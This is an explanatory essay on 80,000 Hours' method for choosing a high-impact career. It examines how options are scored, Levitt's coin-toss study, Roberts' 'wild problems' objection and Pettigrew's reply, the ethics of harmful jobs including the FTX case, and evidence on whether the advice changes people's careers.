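80,000 Hours suggests starting from the base rate, meaning the typical person's chance of succeeding in the field, and adjusting it for personal evidence such as track record. If half of the graduate students in a subject go into academia, and they are the stronger half, a student in the top quarter of the class can guess that they would be in the top half of academics. The rate of improvement is probably a better guide than the current level. People can also ask recruiters which traits matter in the job and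 check whether they have them, or average the opinions of at least five experts. Trying the work is more informative, and so is applying for a lot of jobs, though rejection has its downsides. No single rejection should count for much. Oprah Winfrey, for example, lost an early job as a news anchor after being told she was "unfit for TV".

### Scoring the options

When the tests are over, the user scores each remaining option from one to ten on each priority. Here are two invented jobs:

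| | Role impact | Career capital | Supportive conditions | Personal fit | All four added | Sum of first three × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 28 | 115 |
| Job B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 26 | 144 |

Adding the scores ranks A above B, but multiplying them reverses the order. 80,000 Hours recommends both methods. *How to make tough career decisions* tells users to add their scores, while the framework multiplies by fit. The current guide adds fit as a fourth term in its formula, then explains a few lines later that fit multiplies impact.

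Whether to multiply by the fit score or add it depends on what the scores mean. If a fit of 8 means being twice as good at the job as a fit of 4, multiplying is correct. On a logarithmic scale like the problem rubric's, adding the fit score is equivalent to multiplying. But then the user can't add the scores for role impact and career capital, because that would multiply the two together, and neither is a multiplier of the other. 80,000 Hours doesn't say what scale its one-to-ten scores use. If they are ordinary proportions, the best possible job can have only ten times the role impact of the worst, far less than the differences 80,000 Hours claims between problems.

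Uncertainty about fit can also change which job scores higher. Suppose the user's guesses about fit are as accurate as a structured interview, and the average fit is 5.5. A careful forecaster would move each guess more than halfway towards the average, giving A a fit of 5.3 and B a fit of 6.6. That puts A ahead by about 122 to 118. But if the other scores are equally unreliable and are adjusted in the same way, B leads again. With scores this rough, the totals are too close to show which job is better.

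80,000 Hours tells readers, "Don't blindly use the score to determine your decision". It treats scoring as a way for people to probe their own thinking. After a break, they rank the options again and, if the result feels wrong, try to work out why. Intuition is good for judgments people have practised with quick feedback, such as whether a future boss is trustworthy. It's much worse for predicting how a career will turn out, because people make few such choices and wait years for the results. Another check is to imagine regretting the job two years after taking it and ask what went wrong.

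### When the options look equal

80,000 Hours' *A checklist for making rational career decisions* reassures readers who still can't choose that if two options look very close, picking the wrong one probably does little harm. An experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, reported in *Heads or Tails* (2020), casts doubt on this. In January 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed the participants after two months and again after six, along with friends or relatives some of them had named. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 by people wondering whether to quit their job.

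For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Those who change their lives may differ from those who don't, so Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails:

$$\text{effect of changing} = \frac{\text{average happiness after heads} - \text{average happiness after tails}}{\text{share who changed after heads} - \text{share who changed after tails}}$$

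This estimates the effect on people who let the coin decide, assuming the coin affected their happiness only through their choice. Making an important change had no clear effect on happiness after two months, but after six months it had raised happiness by 2.2 points on a ten-point scale (standard error 0.65).

Quitting a job raised happiness by an estimated 5.2 points at six months, enough to make a miserable person very happy. This estimate is much less reliable than the combined result because the coin raised the share of people who quit by only 7 percentage points, and dividing by 0.07 magnifies any error in the happiness comparison about 14 times. The standard error is 2.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7. Breaking up was the only other important decision with a statistically significant effect of its own at six months. The estimate for going back to school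 was almost exactly zero.

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics*. He received only 8,159 surveys at six months. People who had followed the coin's result were somewhat more likely to reply, which he thinks could account for 25 to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions by then. Reports from friends and relatives gave little sign that people who made a change exaggerated their happiness, but Levitt still calls his results "merely suggestive". The results also concern the participants' own happiness, and the study did not measure how much good they did for others.

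If these people's options had been equally good, changing should have had no effect on average. A decision can be hard because the options are about equally good, or because the chooser can't tell which of two very different options is better. In the second case, the wrong choice can leave them much worse off. Levitt recommends choosing change whenever one can't decide, in his publisher's press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020). 80,000 Hours similarly tells readers of its career guide to quit if they doubt their path. The experiment gives some support to that advice for people who are already close to quitting, but not for everyone with occasional doubts about their job.

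### Upside, ruin and backup plans

A single score hides the range of ways a job could turn out. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining a success scenario and a failure scenario for each option, such as the best and worst 5% of outcomes, and weighting each by its probability. Where a few people have most of the impact, the success scenario usually accounts for most of the expected value.

80,000 Hours tells people who are choosing a job for a couple of years to favour the option with the best upside, as long as the downsides are similar, because they can leave if it goes badly. Suppose founding a charity has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good a year and otherwise does none, while a steady job does 12 units a year. Over a 40-year career, the charity does 400 units in expectation and the steady job does 480. But if failure is obvious after two years and the steady job is still available, the founder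 has a 90% chance of spending the remaining 38 years in that job, which adds about 410 units in expectation. Trying the charity first therefore does about 810 units in expectation.

But if failure leaves the founder too burnt out, indebted or discredited to take the steady job, the extra 410 units disappear and the charity is again the worse choice. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to modify or drop any option with a serious risk of burnout, bankruptcy or a ruined reputation, however well it scores. It is equally cautious about work that could set back a whole field, because people easily underestimate that danger, and about anything that seems harmful by common sense. Within those limits, it encourages people to take long shots to help others while avoiding large personal risks.

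Backup plans make the remaining risks easier to bear. Plan B is a close alternative to plan A, such as staying in the current job for another year if no master's programme offers a place. Plan Z is for when everything goes wrong, and might mean temporary work, living off savings or moving back in with parents. Anyone who would find their plan Z intolerable should change plan A, perhaps by first taking a job that lets them save.

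The order in which someone tries options also matters, because some moves are hard to reverse. Someone who leaves academia after a PhD will struggle to get back in, so an unsure PhD graduate is often better off staying. Someone who hasn't started the PhD should try options outside academia first. Since the next step usually commits a person for only one to four years, 80,000 Hours recommends scheduling a review in six months or a year and listing the signs that would prompt an earlier rethink. For a PhD student who wants an academic career, one such sign might be finishing the degree without a paper in a top journal.

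## Objections to choosing a career by expected impact

80,000 Hours' method requires people to predict how a job will turn out and to know what they want from it. The economist Russ Roberts doubts that anyone can do this for the biggest decisions in life. He wrote his PhD under Gary Becker, who was known for applying economics to marriage and family life, but in his book *Wild Problems* (2022) he argues that economists' usual tools are little help with such decisions. His examples in Pino's interview *Russ Roberts Says There's More to Life Than Maximizing Utility* include which career to choose, whether to marry, whether to have children and where to live.

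### Wild problems

Roberts calls a decision a wild problem if the right path isn't obvious, the pleasures and pains of each path are hidden in advance, and the choice shapes who the chooser becomes. A tame problem is one that data and calculation can solve. *The Independent Review*'s sympathetic review, *Wild Problems* (2023), gives the example of a student with offers from two graduate schools. Choosing between them is a wild problem. Moving to the chosen school may well take more work, but it is a tame problem because it's clear what success would be.

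Roberts' main illustration is Charles Darwin, who listed reasons for and against marrying. The reasons against, such as the loss of free time, seemed to outweigh the reasons for. Darwin nevertheless wrote "Marry" three times at the bottom, followed by "Q.E.D." Justin Petrovich, a statistician who reviewed the book, finds three arguments in it that such a list was bound to fail.

One objection is that people may be unable to imagine the life they are choosing, as Darwin couldn't imagine being married. He could observe other couples, but their experience might not resemble his. Arnold Kling makes the same point about surveys in a review for Econlib. Suppose childless people in their thirties say they are happier than parents of the same age. Some of them may be happy because they can go skiing whenever they like, a reason that doesn't apply to a reader who doesn't ski. The survey also doesn't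 measure how either group will feel when their friends have grandchildren.

Another objection is the "vampire problem", which Roberts takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014). In the thought experiment, drinking blood and sleeping in a coffin sound revolting to humans, but vampires are delighted with their lives and can't understand why they ever went out in daylight. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire has to choose between the values they have now and the values they would have afterwards.

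Roberts also argues that a good life is more than a sum of satisfactions. What he calls flourishing includes integrity, purpose, dignity and autonomy, and he thinks reducing these to one number loses too much. He once asked roughly 120 high-school economics students what to do with a wallet they found when nobody was looking. Almost all said that, according to economics, you should keep the money. Roberts's rule is "Privilege your principles", and he would return the wallet even if he expected to feel no guilt about keeping it. He wants to be an honest person, and he doesn't regard this as an investment in future pleasure.

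Darwin's list is weaker evidence than Roberts needs. Darwin wrote it, saw which option it favored and realized he disagreed, which is a good way to use a list. 80,000 Hours recommends using its scores in much the same way. Roberts also quotes a poem in which Piet Hein recommends tossing a coin to notice which side you were hoping for.

His arguments also apply to some parts of the career formula more than others. He writes mainly about what is good for the chooser, whereas role impact concerns other people. A vaccine protects a child even if the person who delivered it later comes to value different things. The vampire problem therefore mainly undermines the scores for supportive conditions and personal fit, and any list of personal priorities. It affects role impact only indirectly. After ten years at an animal charity, someone may care far more about animals than they did at the start,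 and so give the same job a much higher score. Someone who plans to donate half their salary at 45 may not want to by then.

### Pettigrew's answer to the vampire problem

In Paul's example, the human doesn't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change the human's values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can deal with both difficulties.

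He treats ignorance about one's own future satisfaction like ignorance of any other fact. A student who can't imagine life as a researcher can still talk to researchers and look at surveys. The student might conclude that there is a 70% chance of valuing that life at 8 out of 10 and a 30% chance of valuing it at 3. The expected value is then 6.5, which the student can compare with other options.

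For the change in values, Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves would say. With only a present self and one later self, the value of an option is

$$V = w\,u_{\text{now}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{later}}$$

Here $u_{\text{now}}$ is the student's present rating of the option, $u_{\text{later}}$ is the rating they would give it after it had changed them, and $w$ is the weight on the present rating. Suppose the student rates research at 4 now but would rate it at 9 after some years in the job, and would rate teaching at 6 throughout. With equal weights, research scores 6.5 and teaching scores 6. Teaching scores higher if the present rating gets more than 60% of the weight.

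Calculation is still possible when values change, but the answer depends on the weight *w*, which no evidence about research or teaching can determine. The average also assumes that two selves with different values can share a ten-point scale. Paul also worries that people who choose by statistics about others are no longer choosing from their own point of view. She suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

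### Roberts' exchanges with 80,000 Hours

Roberts put his doubts to 80,000 Hours in Wiblin and Harris's *Russ Roberts on whether it's more effective to help strangers* (2020), an episode of the organisation's podcast. He told Rob Wiblin, then its director of research, that he had become an economist because he turned out to be good at economics as a freshman. He had also liked fiction, and he didn't think anybody could say whether his life would have been worse if he had become an English professor and taught a hundred students a year to love William Faulkner.

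Wiblin said of choosing a career, "It isn't a science, it's just an art." He aimed to help people make slightly better decisions under massive uncertainty. For example, a young person who had never thought about career capital would probably choose a little better after thinking about it. Roberts accepted the word "art" but rejected the idea that people can master living well the way they might master golf. Wiblin agreed, since nobody gets many attempts at a career and the feedback is poor. He compared it to running a company, where some people get much better at making decisions but even the best make a lot of mistakes.

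This is a reasonable defence of the advice, but it concedes a lot. If nobody can tell, even forty years later, whether an economist's career did more good than an English professor's, then nobody can check the scores a student gave the two careers at the start.

Roberts then suggested that the most pressing problem might be a lack of kindness. He did not know how to work on it, and could imagine someone becoming a therapist, a religious leader or a campaigner for atheism. Wiblin replied that 80,000 Hours already listed something similar, the improvement of human values, and would look for a narrower part of the problem that was easier to solve or that others had ignored. Roberts also asked whether, at 65, he should retire to look after his 87-year-old mother. Wiblin answered later, in general terms, that he could be confident of helping his housemates, but preventing a nuclear war would help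 vastly more people, so he thought it worth attempting even with a high chance of failure.

Roberts thinks choosing a career by expected impact underrates how much a helper needs to know. He might clear the alcohol out of a brother's house, because he would know the brother well enough to judge that it would help. He would give a homeless stranger a dollar, and he would never impose a policy on the whole country. Wiblin agreed about alcoholism but pointed out that antibiotics cure bacterial infections in most places, whoever the patient is. That answer works for global health but not for avoiding a war between the US and China, which Roberts said would take a lifetime of study just to begin. Wiblin proposed that hundreds of people divide up the study and advise the rest. Roberts liked the idea but asked how anyone would know which of them to believe.

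They also disagreed about using other people's experience. The writer Julia Galef had suggested a survey of 10,000 people who were unsure about having children. It would ask about their lives, then ask 20 years later whether they were glad of their decision. Roberts objected that people might not admit a mistake even to themselves, and thought novels would be a better guide to parenthood. Wiblin, who was deciding whether to have children, said he would never rely on such a study alone but would like to know which answers predicted regret. That seems right, and it is roughly Pettigrew's method for dealing with ignorance. But a satisfied parent, like a satisfied vampire, may be judging by values that came with the change, so Wiblin couldn't learn from the survey how much his present reluctance should count.

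On EconTalk in May 2026, Roberts defended smaller ways of doing good in a conversation with Todd. Roberts, who loves books, wouldn't call Jeff Bezos's talent wasted even if Bezos had only made books cheaper and easier to get. He also valued businesses that give people meaningful work, and doctors who deliver bad news with love. Todd agreed that making the world richer does good, but said that someone else would eventually have built an Amazon, and that Bezos could do far more good by giving his money away well. He thought day-to-day kindness mattered, but that people should also think about threats to civilisation.

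Todd gave a better answer to the wild-problem argument earlier, when Roberts asked about his general strategy. Todd said that a career is "a series of next steps", and that someone can build a good one without knowing where it leads, provided they keep learning what suits them. Roberts had already remarked that nobody need feel locked in, and he gives similar advice in *Wild Problems*, to "Test-drive the car". Choosing a career is less of a wild problem than becoming a parent in this respect, because people can leave a job.

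Trying a job shows people what it is like, but not whether to judge it by their present values or their later ones. A long trial can also change those values. A graduate who spends two years at a bank to see whether it suits them may acquire expensive tastes and banker friends. If they then report that banking suits them very well, that is partly because the trial changed them. A two-hour conversation with a banker carries less of this risk but reveals less about the job. The list of warning signs that 80,000 Hours recommends would help a little, though the graduate would still have to decide whether to act on it.

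Some readers wonder who Roberts is arguing with. Law & Liberty's *The Economics of Life* accepts his conclusions but calls them common sense, and doubts that even the most rational economist treats marriage as a sum of costs and benefits. When Pino asked whether people really think this way, Roberts said it was impossible to know, because the reasons people give often aren't their real ones. He was warning people who are keen to think of themselves as rational. 80,000 Hours' readers are probably among them, and they have a formula. But the organisation tells them not to obey it, so Roberts' criticism applies mostly to those who obey it anyway.

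### Harmful jobs

Choosing a career by its consequences can also lead to work that seems plainly wrong. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a young family who can't find a job. An older colleague could get him one at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would have to tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's opposition as just another feeling to weigh, when it is one of the commitments that make his life his own.

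MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that if somebody else would have done the harmful work anyway, a person who takes the job and donates the salary may do more good than one who avoids such work. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objected that the paper mentions the damage done by speculating on wheat but doesn't count it as a reason to choose a less harmful career. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran's view that people who packaged mortgages into securities could never repay the harm, even if they donated everything they ever earned. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) argued that harms generally weigh more than benefits of the same size. Few people, for example, would accept a bombing that was sure to kill 100 civilians in order to save 101 others.

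Todd retracted the strongest version of the replaceability argument in 2015. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* now advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even when the benefits seem greater. It argues that such work may violate people's rights and that it damages the worker's reputation, character and motivation. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, and there is usually a harmless alternative that is almost as good. Even convinced consequentialists, who think only outcomes matter, should allow for being wrong, since only 24% of 931 philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards that view.

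The article makes exceptions. If a person is highly confident that a job's benefits are at least 100 times its harms, the benefits may outweigh the moral objections. Below that ratio, the person should usually reject the job if the harm is a means to the good result, the victims haven't consented, one group is exploited or the arrangement is unjust.

80,000 Hours gives the example of someone in finance who earns $200,000 and donates $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimates that the donations do as much good each year as giving $4 million to random Americans, or saving about seven lives. It estimates that the average finance worker does roughly $70,000 of harm a year, and separately puts the harm from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely at $42,000. It concludes that the benefits are over 50 times the harms. If one job did both kinds of harm, the ratio would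 be about 36. Both ratios are below 100, so the details of the job matter. A hedge fund trader who profits from other investors is like a poker player whose opponents agreed to the game. Someone who sells mortgages by hiding the risks is deceiving people, so no donation makes that job acceptable.

This rule implies that George should turn down the laboratory job. Weapons development is on 80,000 Hours' tentative list of jobs to avoid, and slowing the research slightly would not be a hundredfold benefit. Williams might still have been dissatisfied, because most of the article's reasons concern George's usefulness or the chance that he has the wrong moral theory. Only the point about rights comes close to saying that George has no right to trade some things away.

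Sam Bankman-Fried is the hardest case for 80,000 Hours. Its website presented him as a model of earning to give, and he appeared on its podcast. In November 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and a year later a jury convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* says the organisation deeply regrets featuring him so prominently and has changed how it vets such stories. The case shows the danger of a threshold that people apply to themselves, because anyone who expects to give away billions can easily calculate a benefit 100 times the harm. The article that sets this threshold therefore also rules out fraud and theft outright, and says people should be especially suspicious of a calculation that favours their own money, influence or status. The case doesn't show that planning to donate makes people dishonest, since plenty of financiers commit fraud with no such plan.

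### Effects on the people who follow the advice

A more common complaint is that the advice makes people miserable. On the EA Forum, the user lexande said the website had left friends demoralised and alienated, and suggested more caution about recommending it to newcomers. 80,000 Hours replied that it hated the idea of having done this. It pointed out that most people in rich countries can save a life by donating, and called this an incredible feat. That may not console a reader who came for help with a career. In 2019 an anonymous applicant wrote on the same forum about spending a year applying to effective altruist organisations without being hired.

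80,000 Hours accepts some of the blame. According to its list of mistakes, it noticed in 2018 that people were focusing too much on jobs at effective altruist organisations, given how few there were. It published one post to correct this, which wasn't enough, and later added many more jobs at other organisations to its job board. It also didn't properly monitor a form on its website for people who wanted to become China specialists. About 200 people filled it in, and some of them probably took the lack of a reply as a rejection.

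Other problems came from people following the advice. The career guide promoted flexible career capital so strongly that some readers went into consulting, although the staff thought that people who cared about the top problems should usually go straight into work on them. Before 2019, an adviser was also too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person they advised published the research to advance their career, and now fears that it could contribute to dangerous technologies.

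80,000 Hours has tried to limit such damage by explaining how to use its site, though this helps only the people who read the explanations. It wants its claims to influence readers only in proportion to how likely the claims are to be right. In *Advice on how to read our advice*, Todd (2019) encourages readers to treat doing good as one important goal among several. When 80,000 Hours had become the most common way into effective altruism, it also admitted that it is "not the ideal introduction for everyone".

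People who reject these ideas may still find them hard to forget. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) recalls hearing a talk on Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to distant strangers is like walking past a drowning child. Levov, then working on a farm, spent the rest of the day criticizing effective altruism with friends and resolved to forget the argument, but then kept thinking about it. In October 2025, Levov was at an effective altruism conference in New York.

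It is much harder to say how often the advice changes what people do. In a survey by 80,000 Hours (2014), 66 of 205 users (32%) said it had caused them to change their career plans significantly. 80,000 Hours asked them to be "brutally honest", but they had chosen to take part, and staff judged which changes counted. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) found 107 significant changes by the end of 2013, more than 60 of them through that survey. It acknowledged the risk of bias and raised the possibility of a randomised trial.

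An outside check confirmed the bias. Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving contacted some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Several gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had given itself, and Cotra estimated that the review had overstated its impact on these changes by a factor of two. Many of the people already had friends in effective altruism who might have persuaded them anyway. 80,000 Hours teaches its readers to estimate their counterfactual impact but had misjudged its own, and it called this the most important mistake it found in 2019.

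Later surveys have the same weakness. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 61% named it as the effective altruism resource that most influenced their careers, but 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced them too. The closest thing to a proper test is a pair of randomised trials by Animal Advocacy Careers, one of hour-long advice calls in the style of 80,000 Hours and one of a nine-week online course. It registered both designs in advance and found tentative signs that each service helped, but it couldn't draw firm conclusions because of problems with the methods.
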